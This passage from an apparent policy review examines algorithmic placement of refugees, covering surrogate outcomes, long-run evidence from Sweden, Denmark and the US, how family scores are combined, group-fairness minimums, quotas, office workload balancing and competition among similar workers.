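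More than three-quarters of the counted benefit is support that the federal government stops paying to the cantons. That support generally ends once a refugee earns CHF 600 a month. A refugee whose part-time job pays just over that amount might be hardly better off, and the canton might still have to help with the rent, but the federal government would still save the full amount of its support.

Other ways of helping refugees into work have produced similar or larger gains at a much higher cost. Bansak and colleagues compare their result with four programmes that other researchers have evaluated:

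| Programme | Gain in employment |
|---|---|
| Swiss placement algorithm | 4.6 points in month 36 |
| Denmark, about 430 extra hours of language training | 4.2 points on average over 18 years, in full-time equivalents |
| Germany, 600-hour integration courses | About 5 points after one year |
| Sweden, language teaching with work practice and help finding a job | 15 points, at about CHF 2,400 per person |
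| Italy, job mentoring and subsidized internships | 10 points, at about CHF 3,000 per person |

The Danish effect is an average over 18 years, while the Swiss one comes from a single month, so it is too early to call them equally valuable. A government can also do both, since a well-placed refugee can still take a language course. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller 2026), a review of 181 publications, concludes that the available evidence on costs favours lifting work restrictions, improving placement and paying for services with lasting benefits. The review cites only one randomized trial of outcome-based matching, so the case for improving placement by algorithm still depends heavily on the Swiss result.

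### What the trial did not measure

The trial did not measure wages, so the treatment group could have worked more months in worse-paid jobs. The rise in open-ended contracts makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. SEM could check by comparing the two groups' pension contributions.

The researchers also did not ask refugees about their health, their friendships or their satisfaction with where they lived. A government might accept a modest gain in employment more readily if it knew nothing else had got worse.

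The main outcome is the average employment of adults, so children do not count towards it. Some family members are missing from the data altogether. About 36% of the adults were married, but the 2,000 cases included only 2,156 adults, so more than half of the married adults must have been the only adult in their case. Some of their spouses and children may have been abroad and joined them later, and a canton that suits someone living alone may suit their family less well.

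Hainmueller reports that one cut to refugees' benefits briefly raised employment but worsened their children's long-run outcomes. Matching takes no money from families, so there is no particular reason to expect the same harm from it, but three years of employment records for adults would not show such harm if it occurred.

The trial's follow-up also ended when the employment gap was widest. The treatment group may have kept its lead since then, or the comparison group may have caught up as its members learned the language and got to know the local job market. The first refugees in the trial have now been in their cantons for more than six years, and employers still report their jobs to SEM, so a longer follow-up would mainly require a new extract from the register.

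## Whether early employment predicts later outcomes

Refugees who find work soon after arriving tend to be doing better years later than those who don't. But a placement tool chooses where refugees live, so early work is a good proxy for their later welfare only if the places that raise early work also raise it. Early and later effects can differ, as in the Swiss trial, where the algorithm made almost no difference to employment in the first year but a clear difference by the end of the third.

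### Predicting people and ranking places

Someone who finds a job within 90 days probably has some advantage, such as good health, a useful trade or a head start in the language, and will probably still have that advantage three years later. Early work would therefore predict later work even if the first job didn't improve anyone's prospects. A placement tool can change only the town where a person is placed, and the same person might find work sooner in one town but be better off later in another.

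Suppose officials send 100 refugees at random to each of two towns. Hotels in town A hire newcomers quickly for the season and then let many go. Employers in town B hire slowly but keep people on.

| | Town A | Town B | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees with a job at 90 days | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, in work at three years | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Refugees without a job at 90 days | 40 | 60 | 100 |
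| Of these, in work at three years | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| All refugees in work at three years | 38 | 56 | 94 |

Across both towns, 62% of people with an early job are in work at three years, compared with 32% of those without one. The same pattern holds within each town. Yet town A has 50% more early jobs than town B and far fewer people in work at three years. A researcher who checked only whether early work predicts later work would find a strong correlation and might wrongly conclude that town A is the better place.

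Fixed quotas limit the harm from ignoring town B's benefit, because a benefit that town B gave everyone equally would not change who should go there. Ignoring it does harm if many of town B's places can go unfilled, as some affiliates' places could in the years when HIAS's arrivals fell far below capacity. It also does harm if some people would gain much more from town B than others, because the tool may then give places there to people who would gain less.

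Under fixed quotas, a proxy has to identify who gains most from each place. This is hard to check because most long-run research measures the average effect of a place and provides little evidence about which refugees it suits.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test cancer drugs. They want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer, but finding out can take years, so they often measure tumour size instead. An early outcome used in this way is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of a long-term effect, and when that estimate will be wrong.

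Their method needs two sets of data. An older set records people's early results and their long-term outcome. A newer set comes from an experiment or natural experiment and has only early results so far. The researcher first uses the older data to predict the long-term outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early results, and X is the set of traits people had beforehand, such as age and education. The prediction μ is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the newer data and compares the groups. If assignment was random, this comparison is simply

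estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the comparison group

With a single surrogate, this means multiplying the effect on the surrogate by the strength of its link with the long-term outcome. In the example, the share of refugees with early jobs is 20 percentage points higher in town A than in town B, and people with early jobs are 30 points more likely to be working at three years. The index therefore predicts that employment at three years will be 6 points higher in town A (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06), but it is actually 18 points lower.

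Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the right answer on average under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, meaning the groups in the newer data must be comparable once the researcher adjusts for their traits. Random placement satisfies this assumption.

The second assumption, surrogacy, fails in the example. It requires that, among people with the same traits and the same early results, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. Two similar refugees who both have a job at 90 days would need to be equally likely to have one at three years, whichever town they live in. But early workers in town A have a 50% chance of being in work at three years, compared with 80% in town B.

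Early employment can fail as a surrogate for later outcomes if a town affects later life in ways other than through the first job, such as through a good college or a safe neighbourhood. It can also fail if something researchers can't see, such as health, affects both early and later work. Healthy refugees might find jobs sooner and keep them longer, which would make early jobs look more useful than they are. A town where nearly everybody gets an early job, healthy or not, would then score too high.

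Athey and colleagues also derive the size of the error when only surrogacy fails. Written for two towns, it is

true effect − estimated effect = E[(μ_A − μ_B) × ρ(1 − ρ) / (p(1 − p))]

Here μ_A and μ_B are the expected long-term outcomes in each town for people with the same traits and early results, ρ is the share of those people who live in town A, and p is the share of everyone with those traits, whatever their early results, who lives there. In the example, town A is 30 points worse for people with an early job and 20 points worse for people without one, an average of 25. Since ρ is 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.24 for both, and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The error is −0.25 × 0.24 / 0.25 = −0.24, the gap between the predicted lead of 6 points and the actual deficit of 18.

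The third assumption, comparability, is that early results are linked to the long-term outcome in the same way in the older and newer data. A recession or a placement tool could change this link. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product, so clicks are a reasonable surrogate for sales, but an advertiser who switches to clickbait gets more clicks without more sales. Similarly, past refugees with early jobs may have found them in many kinds of towns, while a tool that maximizes early jobs would send more people to towns with many jobs that are quick to find but don't last.

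Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible, because each can capture a way that placement affects later outcomes that the others miss. An agency could record each refugee's wages, contract type and language test score as well as whether they have a job. A town that does well on all of these would be less likely to prove a bad place to live than one that does well on employment alone.

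### A test with job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The programme had randomized trials and nine years of employment records, though its participants were not refugees. In Riverside County, where staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, the treatment group had 4,405 people and the comparison group had 1,040. Employment over the nine years averaged 6.4 percentage points higher in the treatment group.

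The researchers set Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them. They built the index from records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates. The table compares the index's estimates with those from the simplest alternative, assuming that the average gain so far will last.

| Early data used | Average gain so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
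|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual nine-year gain | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The average gain over the first year and a half was almost twice the nine-year average, because the programme's effect later faded. The averages imply that the effect was about 2 points in the last three years. The index accounted for the fading because people elsewhere who found work early had often lost it again. Its estimate was within half a point of the actual nine-year average.

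With one quarter of data, roughly the 90 days that American resettlement agencies use, the index's estimate was about a sixth of the true gain. Most of the programme's effect had not yet appeared. Athey and colleagues could confirm that surrogacy failed after one quarter, because people with the same traits and first-quarter results still did about 5 points better over nine years if they had been in the programme. After six quarters, this difference was 0.4 points and could easily have been chance.

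The comparability assumption held up less well. Even with six quarters of data, later employment was about 1 point lower in Riverside than among similar people in the other counties, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still close to the actual long-term result, but a researcher without that result couldn't have known this. When Athey and colleagues assumed comparability but not surrogacy, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, which made it easier for the index to predict.

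SEM could run a similar test on the trial's comparison group. It could compare people with the same traits and the same first-year employment record, and check whether their canton still affected their employment in the third year. If it did, first-year employment would be an incomplete surrogate. The American agencies could not test 90-day employment this way because they lacked records of later outcomes.

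### Effects that last ten years or more

Some of the longest-running evidence on refugees comes from Sweden, where the government began assigning them to municipalities in 1985, based largely on housing. *Do when and where matter?* (Åslund and Rooth, 2003) followed 46,967 refugees aged 19 to 55 who received residence permits between 1987 and 1991. The government placed about 90% of refugees in those years. Placement officers never met the refugees but did consider their education and family size, both of which researchers can adjust for.

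For at least ten years after arriving, refugees sent to municipalities with high unemployment earned less and were less likely to work. The records end in 1998, so the ten-year results come only from people who arrived in 1987 and 1988. National unemployment rose from under 2% in 1990 to 10% in 1993, and refugees who entered the labour market during that recession were still behind earlier arrivals five to seven years after immigrating.

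There are two likely reasons the effect lasts so long. A spell without work may do lasting damage, which economists call scarring, because skills fade and employers distrust gaps in a work history. Or refugees may stay in towns where jobs remain scarce. Åslund and Rooth found signs of scarring, because unemployment at arrival still seemed to matter after they adjusted for current local unemployment. Norwegian evidence on resettled refugees suggests the second explanation. Those sent to areas where other immigrants did well earned more for up to six years, but the advantage disappeared after researchers adjusted for current conditions in the same area.

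If scarring is the main cause, getting refugees into work quickly is valuable in itself, and early employment is a fairly good objective for a placement tool. If the main cause is that bad labour markets stay bad, early employment is useful only as a sign of a healthy local economy. It would be an unreliable sign, because a town with a high turnover of seasonal jobs could also have high early employment.

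Neither result directly supports the 90-day measure. The Swedish research measured local unemployment, which depends on the whole local economy and not on how fast refugees find their first job. Refugees in Sweden also spent an average of 18 months in an introduction programme, where they mostly learned the language and were not expected to work. Very few could have had a job at 90 days in any municipality, yet the choice of municipality affected them for a decade.

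Placement also affects children in ways that their parents' employment may not reflect. Damm and Dustmann (2014), in *Does Growing Up in a High Crime Neighborhood Affect Youth Criminal Behavior?*, studied refugee families whom Denmark assigned to neighbourhoods almost at random between 1986 and 1998. Boys were more likely to be convicted of crimes later if a larger share of the young people in their first neighbourhood had convictions, particularly for violent crime. The number of crimes committed there had no such effect, so the other young people seem to have mattered more than the crime itself. A tool that placed these families by the parents' chance of work would not have accounted for this risk.

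The clearest case of parents and children faring differently is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment on poor families in public housing, not refugees. Between 1994 and 1998, the government held a lottery for about 4,600 families in five large cities. Some won vouchers they could use only in neighbourhoods where less than 10% of people were poor. More than a decade later, the adults who had won these vouchers were no more likely to work and earned no more than those who had won nothing, but their physical and mental health was better.

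Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz later looked up the children's tax records. They reported in 2016 that children who moved with such a voucher before age 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than they would have otherwise. Those who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost slightly. An algorithm trained on the adults' employment would have rated the new neighbourhoods no better than the old ones, even though moving there greatly raised young children's later earnings.

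Refugees face different obstacles, so the 31% figure may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that a neighbourhood can help a family a great deal without helping the parents find work. Even accurate data on the parents' employment, collected more than ten years later, can fail to reflect that benefit.

### A job soon or the language first

Language classes take time that refugees could otherwise spend working or looking for work, so they often lower employment at first and may raise it later. Programmes that push people to take a job immediately can raise employment at first and lower it later. The effects of both kinds of programme show whether an early gain in employment usually lasts, although neither kind moves anyone to a different town.

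Denmark's 1999 reform expanded language teaching for refugees and raised their employment over the following 18 years. Denmark later switched to a work-first policy for refugees who received residency from October 2016. Job centres had previously classed only about 5% of new arrivals as ready for work, often because the others didn't speak Danish. Under the new rules, centres had to treat nearly everyone as ready, make them search for jobs, and start their on-the-job training within a month.

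Men who arrived under the new rules were about 10 percentage points more likely to have had a job within a year, an increase of around a third. But many of the jobs were insecure and offered few hours. After about 15 months, the gains in hours and earnings had disappeared, and the reform never reduced the share of men on welfare benefits. During the first year, the men spent about two more weeks in on-the-job training and about two fewer weeks in the classroom. More of them went on to further education, which could help them later, so the long-run effect is uncertain.

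Women gained almost nothing, perhaps because they received only about one extra day of on-the-job training. All these figures come from comparing people who arrived shortly before and after the change, while the Danish economy was improving. Adjusting for the trend over time halves the estimated effects on men, though they remain substantial.

An Italian trial had better results. *Fast-Tracked Jobs Help Asylum Seekers Integrate Faster* (Abbiati, Battistin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a programme that gave asylum seekers in Piedmont a job mentor, help finding a placement and, for about a fifth of participants, a subsidized internship. The trial covered 1,262 people in 260 reception centres, and a lottery decided which half of the centres could offer the programme. After 18 months, the programme had raised participants' earnings by about 30% and their employment rate by 10 percentage points,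 not counting anyone on a subsidized internship as employed.

The share of participants who could speak, read, write and understand Italian well also rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, to roughly double the original level. Participants were much more likely to meet Italians outside the reception centre. In this case, a programme aimed at early work improved other parts of life too, as people who defend employment as an objective would expect.

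The evidence is stronger for language and friendships than for employment. Abbiati and colleagues could compare centres chosen by lottery for the first two outcomes. They estimated the 10-point employment gain from changes in each person's work after joining, because the pandemic and administrative delays led people to join at different times and not at random. A survey that used the lottery gave a similar employment effect.

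The results in the two countries probably differ because of what the early jobs replaced. Danish refugees already had a long language course, and on-the-job training took time away from it. Most Italian reception centres offered little support, so a job displaced less, and an internship may have been the best available chance to practise the language. Abbiati and colleagues also followed people for only 18 months. Some of the Danish gains had vanished by then, but the full benefit of the Danish language reform took much longer to appear.

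More language teaching doesn't always help refugees find work. A short emergency course in Germany had no detectable effect on refugees' employment over two years, while a more comprehensive German programme raised it considerably. For a placement tool, the quality of a town's courses may matter more than whether it has any.

The latest evidence doesn't favour either approach outright. In a review published in November 2026, Hainmueller finds lasting gains from intensive language training and from some employment programmes. Bans on working can lower refugees' employment for years after the bans end, which suggests that keeping people out of work harms them, but this doesn't show that rushing them into any available job helps them as much.

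Two other policies in the review had early employment effects that faded. Refugees who lived with private hosts found work sooner than those in public housing, and they still received fewer benefits after the employment gap had closed. A cut to benefits raised employment at first but had almost no effect on it after five years, and it harmed children in the long run. Both policies would have looked successful to a researcher who had only the first year's employment figures.

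An early rise in employment can therefore be followed by very different outcomes, depending on what caused it. The same is probably true of differences in early employment between towns. One town may have many refugees in work at 90 days because its employers train newcomers, and another because its agency sends everyone to the nearest warehouse and has no language class. The two towns would look the same in a 90-day record of who has a job.

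### The cost of waiting

A longer time horizon avoids some of these mistakes but slows the feedback to the model. If a factory closes or a new group of refugees arrives, a tool with SEM's three-year target will keep using the old pattern long after a tool with a 90-day target could have learned the new one.

Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, studied this trade-off with Dutch records. They imagined placing the asylum seekers who arrived between June and August 2018 in the 35 labour market regions of the Netherlands. The goal was to maximize the share of time they would work over two years, and there were three ways to predict it:

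| Approach | What it predicts | Arrivals it can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Work over two years | Before June 2016 |
| Proxy | Work over one year | Before June 2017 |
| Hybrid | Work over two years, using first-year work as a step | Both groups |

The hybrid approach first learns from the older arrivals how first-year work relates to two-year work. It then applies this relationship to the newer arrivals, whose first-year results are known, and uses their predicted two-year results to train the model:

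hybrid prediction = E_new[ E_old[Y₂ | Y₁, X] | X = x ]

Y₁ is the one-year outcome, Y₂ is the two-year outcome, and X is the person's traits. The inner part is a surrogate index, built from people who arrived earlier instead of people in another county.

Suppose that 20% of older arrivals of some type had a job after one year. After two years, 70% of those with a job at that point were employed, as were 30% of those without one. Overall, 38% were employed after two years, so the standard approach predicts 38% for the next arrival of that type. Among newer arrivals of the same type, 40% have a job after one year, so the hybrid approach predicts 46% (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30). The proxy approach uses the 40% itself, which is up to date but measures employment after one year rather than two.

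Bansak and colleagues show why the hybrid should usually do better if the world changes through many small, random shocks. Changes between the newer arrivals and the present affect all three approaches equally. Changes between the older and newer arrivals add the following error, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how large those changes were:

- Standard: κ × E[(Y₂ − E[Y₂ | X])²]
- Hybrid: κ × E[(Y₂ − E[Y₂ | Y₁, X])²]

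Each expression multiplies the size of the change by how much of the outcome the known facts leave unexplained. The hybrid's error is smaller because first-year employment explains much of two-year employment. The proxy approach has an error even if nothing changes, because it predicts a different outcome from the one the agency wants.

On the Dutch data, the hybrid's squared prediction error was 20% to 25% smaller than that of either alternative. The hybrid also produced the largest estimated gain in employment, followed closely by the proxy approach and then the standard approach. In these data, old information was a bigger problem than an imperfect proxy. When the team made the proxy worse by scrambling the first-year results of half the people, the proxy approach lost much of its gain, but the hybrid still did better than the standard approach.

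This is a fairly easy test for a proxy, because the first year makes up half of the two-year outcome and the two are bound to be closely related. The first ninety days make up only a twelfth of the three years that SEM's target covers, and they don't overlap at all with the period when a child's earnings are measured at 25. The employment gains are also estimates from past data, since the study did not use the hybrid method to place refugees.

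The Dutch design has one advantage over a single national index. The team fitted separate models for each region, so an early job could count for more in one region than in another. In the invented example, the older data would show that half of town A's early workers were still in work at three years, compared with 80% in town B. The hybrid would then rank the towns correctly, as long as those patterns still held. The drawback is that each model is fitted to data from fewer people.

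A sudden, temporary shock can make the hybrid worse than the standard approach. Bansak and colleagues give the example of a pandemic that affects only the newer arrivals. If the economy then returns to normal, the older data are the better guide, but the hybrid has been trained on an exceptional year. SEM could have faced this problem in the trial. First-year records from 2020 would have shown that hotels and restaurants had stopped hiring, which was useful to the model while they stayed closed. But the same records would have been misleading for people placed in late 2021, who would spend most of their three years in a recovered economy.

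In ordinary years, the hybrid might suit SEM well. The trial's comparison group worked 14% of the months in their first two years, almost the same as the Dutch rate, so the hybrid would have a similar amount of early employment to learn from. But predicting three-year outcomes from one year is harder than predicting two-year outcomes, and SEM would still need its three-year results to check whether the hybrid was working.

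Some outcomes take too long to appear for a placement tool to use them. A Swedish refugee's earnings after ten years, or a Danish boy's convictions as an adult, are of little use in working out which employers are hiring today. But a government with old placement records could test its proxy, early employment, by checking whether the places where refugees found work soonest were also the places where they and their children later did well.

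## How gains are shared among people and places

Even with perfect predictions, who benefits from a placement tool depends on the quotas and on how the tool combines different people's chances of work. Officials can change either without changing the outcome the tool measures.

### Adding up a family

Suppose a couple could go to either of two towns. In town A, one partner has a 0.70 chance of finding work and the other 0.05. In town B, each has a 0.40 chance. Which town the software ranks higher depends on how it combines their chances.

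| Family score | Town A | Town B | Higher score | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the adults' chances | 0.375 | 0.40 | B | The Swiss tool |
| Sum of the chances | 0.75 | 0.80 | B | Annie |
| Chance that at least one works | 0.715 | 0.64 | A | The main 2018 test |
| Highest chance in the family | 0.70 | 0.40 | A | A variant in the 2018 test |
| Lowest chance in the family | 0.05 | 0.40 | B | A variant in the 2018 test |

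The third score for town A is 1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.715. This formula assumes that one partner's success has no effect on the other's, a simplification that Bansak and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. The assumption is doubtful for parents of small children, because one of them may have to stay at home whenever the other works. If the two never work at the same time, the chance that at least one has a job is the sum of their individual chances, and town B scores higher than town A.

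All the family scores that Bansak and colleagues tried in 2018 produced considerable gains in their backtests, so those results give little reason to prefer one over another. The choice is mostly a judgement about what a family needs. Counting families with at least one worker makes sense if the aim is to get every household off full public support. Averaging or adding the adults' chances of work also counts a second job, which may be what lifts a family out of poverty. In the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues used the average because the migration authority, SEM, asked them to.

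Whether an algorithm averages or adds family members' chances of work doesn't change which town is best for a given family, but it can change which family gets a slot. Suppose a slot in a popular town would raise a single adult's chance of work by 0.20, or raise both partners' chances in a couple by 0.12 each. If each case takes one slot, averaging gives it to the single adult (0.20 against 0.12), while adding gives it to the couple (0.24 against 0.20).

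Annie's capacities count people, so a couple with four children takes up six slots but can fill at most two jobs. This favors placing single people in towns with good job prospects. In Trapp and colleagues' backtest, many single-person cases went to just three affiliates with good job prospects for many kinds of refugees. Other affiliates received much larger families on average.

Trapp and colleagues worried that agencies would see this as unfair and that support for resettlement would suffer, so some of their scenarios required a minimum average family size at every affiliate. A minimum of two people lowered the predicted gain in employment by only four percentage points. A minimum of three exceeded the average family size across all cases, 2.55, so the optimizer left 79 of the 329 cases without a place and the gain fell to 7%.

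### How a higher total can hurt a group

Maximizing total employment can also work against whole groups of refugees. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two towns with 50 slots each. Members of the first group have a 0.9 chance of work in the better town and 0.7 in the other. For the second group, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1.

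| Assignment | Jobs in the stronger group | Jobs in the weaker group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group gets the better town | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Each group gets half of each town | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Weaker group gets the better town | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The better town would double the weaker group's employment rate, but that adds only 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the stronger group. An algorithm that maximizes total employment therefore sends the entire weaker group to the worse town. Freund and colleagues point out that the same happens whenever a good town multiplies everyone's chances of employment by the same factor.

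Random placement would give each group about half of the places in each town. Compared with that, maximizing employment leaves the weaker group with a third fewer jobs, so a government that replaced random placement with such a tool could make some refugees worse off. The Swiss trial's distributional tests compared the two arms as a whole, so they could not show whether a particular group was worse off.

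The trial's origin quotas offered some protection by preventing the algorithm from sending all the Afghans to the weakest labour markets. But the algorithm could still have given older Afghans the slots that would have benefited younger Afghans less.

### A minimum for every group

Freund and colleagues propose a more general protection. Officials first divide refugees into groups, for example by age, education or country of origin. They then choose a rule that sets a minimum for each group's average predicted chance of work. The paper tests three such rules:

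- The random rule sets the minimum at what the group would get if its members were spread across all places in proportion to capacity.
- The proportional rule gives each group its share of the slots in every place, finds the best assignment within the group, and uses the result as the minimum.
- The maxmin rule finds the assignment that makes the lowest group average as high as possible, and uses that average as the minimum for everyone.

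In the two-town example, the first two rules both set a minimum of 0.15 for the weaker group, which is the result in the middle row. The maxmin rule sets the minimum at 0.20, so the whole weaker group must go to the better town and total employment falls by 10%.

The algorithm builds on the slot prices that Annie 2.0 uses. When a case from group g arrives, it goes to the place j that maximizes

(1 + λ_g) × w_j − μ_j

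Here w_j is the case's predicted chance of work in place j, and μ_j is the price of a slot there. The new term, λ_g, gives employment more weight in groups that would otherwise miss their minimum, and is zero for groups that would meet it anyway.

In the example, suppose the price of a slot is 0.15 higher in the better town than in the other town. The stronger group gains 0.20 there and the weaker group 0.10, so only the stronger group's gain exceeds the price difference. An amplifier of 1.5 for the weaker group adds 1.5 times its gain, so the 0.10 counts as 0.25. The price difference might then rise to 0.22, which is more than the stronger group's gain, and the weaker group would get the slots. The software calculates the prices and amplifiers in advance from the arrivals it expects.

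This works poorly for very small groups. If only two families from some country arrive all year, both may come after the best slots are filled. A more conservative algorithm reserves some slots in every place. When a group is falling behind, the algorithm occasionally sends one of its members to the place where that person's score is highest, even if a later arrival could benefit more from the slot.

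Freund and colleagues tested both versions on 1,175 American cases from 26 countries of origin and 1,543 Dutch cases grouped by age or education. An ordinary employment-maximizing algorithm met the random minimum for most groups. It sometimes fell far short of the minimums set by the other two rules, and in some tests the group furthest below its minimum reached less than half of it on average. The amplified version brought that group to at least 91% of its minimum in the Dutch tests, and the conservative version brought it to at least 92% in the American tests.

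The table shows how much the conservative version reduces predicted employment. Each figure is the predicted total as a share of the hindsight optimum without a fairness rule.

| Groups | No fairness rule | Random | Proportional | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch cases by age | 98% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Dutch cases by education | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| American cases by country of origin | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

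The largest loss is three percentage points, much less than the 10% in the two-town example. Real groups are more mixed, so the optimizer can often find two people from different groups who would gain almost equally from the same slot. Freund and colleagues describe one person whose chances of finding work in two towns are 0.70 and 0.40, and another, from a different group, whose chances are 0.68 and 0.39. Swapping them changes total employment by 0.01 jobs but moves about 0.3 of a job from one group to the other.

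These results treat the predictions as correct. A small group could meet its minimum in the predictions but miss it in reality, because the model has data on few past refugees from that group. A group's average can also meet the minimum when a few members do well and many do badly.

The method also does not cover overlapping groups. A 58-year-old who left school at twelve can count as older or as less educated, but not both, and a family is placed in its main applicant's group. Amplifying employment also does not help people with almost no chance of a job anywhere, such as the woman with kidney disease, who would still need a rule about medical care.

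The team developed the method for GeoMatch, but the Swiss trial used its original optimizer throughout. There is some demand for the method. Sjef van Grinsven, a director at the Dutch reception agency, told the researchers that fairness was "an absolute necessity" for an organization like his.

### What population and origin quotas give up

Governments also have to share refugees among places, and population quotas like Switzerland's do so without regard to where the jobs are.

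In HIAS's data, the predicted gain rose from 32% to 35% when each affiliate could take 10% more people than it actually did. In their American test of 2018, Bansak and colleagues also found that slightly looser capacity limits would increase the gain. Neither calculation accounts for the extra housing and school places that the towns with the best prospects would have to find.

Origin quotas also have a drawback, because refugees of a given nationality may do better in some places than in others. Two likely reasons are language and the presence of people from the same country.

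*Language Roulette* (Auer, 2017) examines how language affected the job prospects of asylum seekers who registered with Swiss job centres between 2000 and 2012. Officials had assigned them to cantons without regard to language, and caseworkers later assessed their language skills in person. Those who spoke the language of their region were substantially more likely to find work. The results also suggest that a language course can make up for a mismatch. The sample covers only registered jobseekers, a small minority of asylum seekers, so the results could be misleading if language affects who registers. But Bansak and colleagues cite both Auer and a 2023 study by Schmid for the large gap in employment at the French–German language border.

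The amount of this benefit lost to an origin quota depends on how many people of each nationality speak each local language. Suppose French-speaking cantons must take a quarter of each nationality. If everyone from a country speaks French, three-quarters of them have to live where they don't know the language. If only a quarter speak French, the quota allows all the French speakers to go to French-speaking cantons and the rest elsewhere.

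In the second case, the obstacle is that SEM's register does not show whether a Turkish or Afghan refugee has learned French. Asking refugees would be an easy way to gain some of the benefit without changing the quotas, although few of those nationalities may speak any Swiss language when they arrive.

Networks of people from the same country seem to matter less. Bansak and colleagues cite earlier Swiss research by Martén, Hainmueller and Hangartner, who found that a 10% larger network in the canton raised a refugee's chance of working three years after arrival by about 0.3 percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion, a 50% larger network would add about 1.5 points. A government would have to concentrate nationalities quite heavily to gain much this way.

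Many governments want to avoid such concentration because they worry about segregation and a few places taking most of the newcomers. Employment figures can show how many fewer refugees would find work under an origin quota, but not whether avoiding segregation is worth that loss.

### Spreading the work through the year

A yearly quota does not control when people arrive. In tests on American data, Bansak and Paulson found that maximizing employment left each local office idle about 18% of the time. The rest of the time, the average office had a backlog of more than 15 cases. The algorithm tends to send refugees of similar backgrounds, who often arrive close together, to the same place. Knowing the whole year's arrivals in advance did not solve the problem.

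Their remedy is to subtract a charge for waiting from each place's score:

adjusted score = w_j − γ × (wait at place j)

The wait is the time the office needs to deal with the cases it already has. Bansak and Paulson measure it in periods, and one new case arrives nationally in each period. The number γ (gamma) sets how much employment the agency will give up to avoid one period of waiting.

Suppose an office can settle one case every 20 periods and already has two. A new family would wait about 39 periods. With γ at 0.005, the penalty for that wait is 0.195, so the office would have to raise the family's chance of work by almost 20 percentage points more than an office with no backlog, other things being equal.

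At that value of γ, the average backlog fell from 15.4 cases to 1.9, and idle time fell from 212 of 1,175 periods to 51. Predicted employment fell by only 2%.

Balancing may reduce employment even less than predicted, because the predictions assume that an office helps every family equally well, however busy it is. Families arrive whether or not the staff have time for them, and if overworked staff find jobs for fewer people, spreading the work could increase employment. Balancing also gives later models more varied data. When Bansak and Paulson shuffled the order of arrivals 100 times, the same case went to an average of 13 different places with balancing and 8 without.

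### When similar workers share a town

A refugee's prospects can depend on where others go, partly because of overworked offices and partly because of competition for jobs. Most placement tools predict each person's chance of work separately and add up the chances, so they can overestimate how many nurses will find work in a town with only one opening for a nurse.

*Migration as Submodular Optimization* (Gölz and Procaccia, 2018) shows how adding up refugees' individual chances of employment can lead an optimizer to choose a worse placement. In a simplified example, two nurses each have a 0.6 chance of qualifying to work in town A and a 0.4 chance in town B, and each town has one vacancy. The optimizer sends both nurses to A because their chances there add up to 1.2 jobs. But A can employ only one of them, so the expected number of jobs is the chance that at least one qualifies, which is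 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Sending one nurse to each town gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 expected jobs.

The second nurse adds only 0.24 jobs in A, though she would have added 0.6 had she been alone. Mathematicians call a total with such diminishing returns submodular. If S is a set of placements, T is a larger set that includes S, and x is one more placement that is in neither, then

f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

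where f is the expected number of people in work. In words, an extra person adds at least as many jobs when fewer others are already there.

Gölz and Procaccia model this competition in three ways. In the first, people qualify independently, but the number of vacancies in their profession caps how many can work. In the second, they apply for the remaining jobs one after another. In the third, somebody matches all the workers and jobs in a town to fill as many jobs as possible.

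Finding the best assignment is impractical under such models. Gölz and Procaccia build the assignment step by step, each time adding the placement that increases expected employment the most. If the employment estimates are accurate, this method always achieves at least a third of the best possible total, and it usually does much better. In simulations with 100 people, two professions and 100 jobs, it often produced at least 10% more employment than choosing the assignment with the highest sum of individual chances of employment.

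The 10% figure may be too high for real refugees. In the simulations, each person had the same underlying chance of success with an employer in every town, so the towns differed mainly in their vacancies. Real towns also differ in other ways that an ordinary tool can already use. Gölz and Procaccia considered separate predictions quite reasonable for refugee resettlement at its current scale, but were more concerned about larger programmes and labour migration. They gave the example of Israel, which received about 331,000 Jewish immigrants from the Soviet Union in 1990 and 1991. Many were engineers and doctors, for whom there were too few jobs.

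There are better ways to search for a good assignment. *Migrant Resettlement by Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2023), for example, applies an evolutionary algorithm to the same problem. But researchers lack data on how strongly refugees compete. Gölz and Procaccia found no suitable records, and at least one major American agency did not record refugees' occupations.

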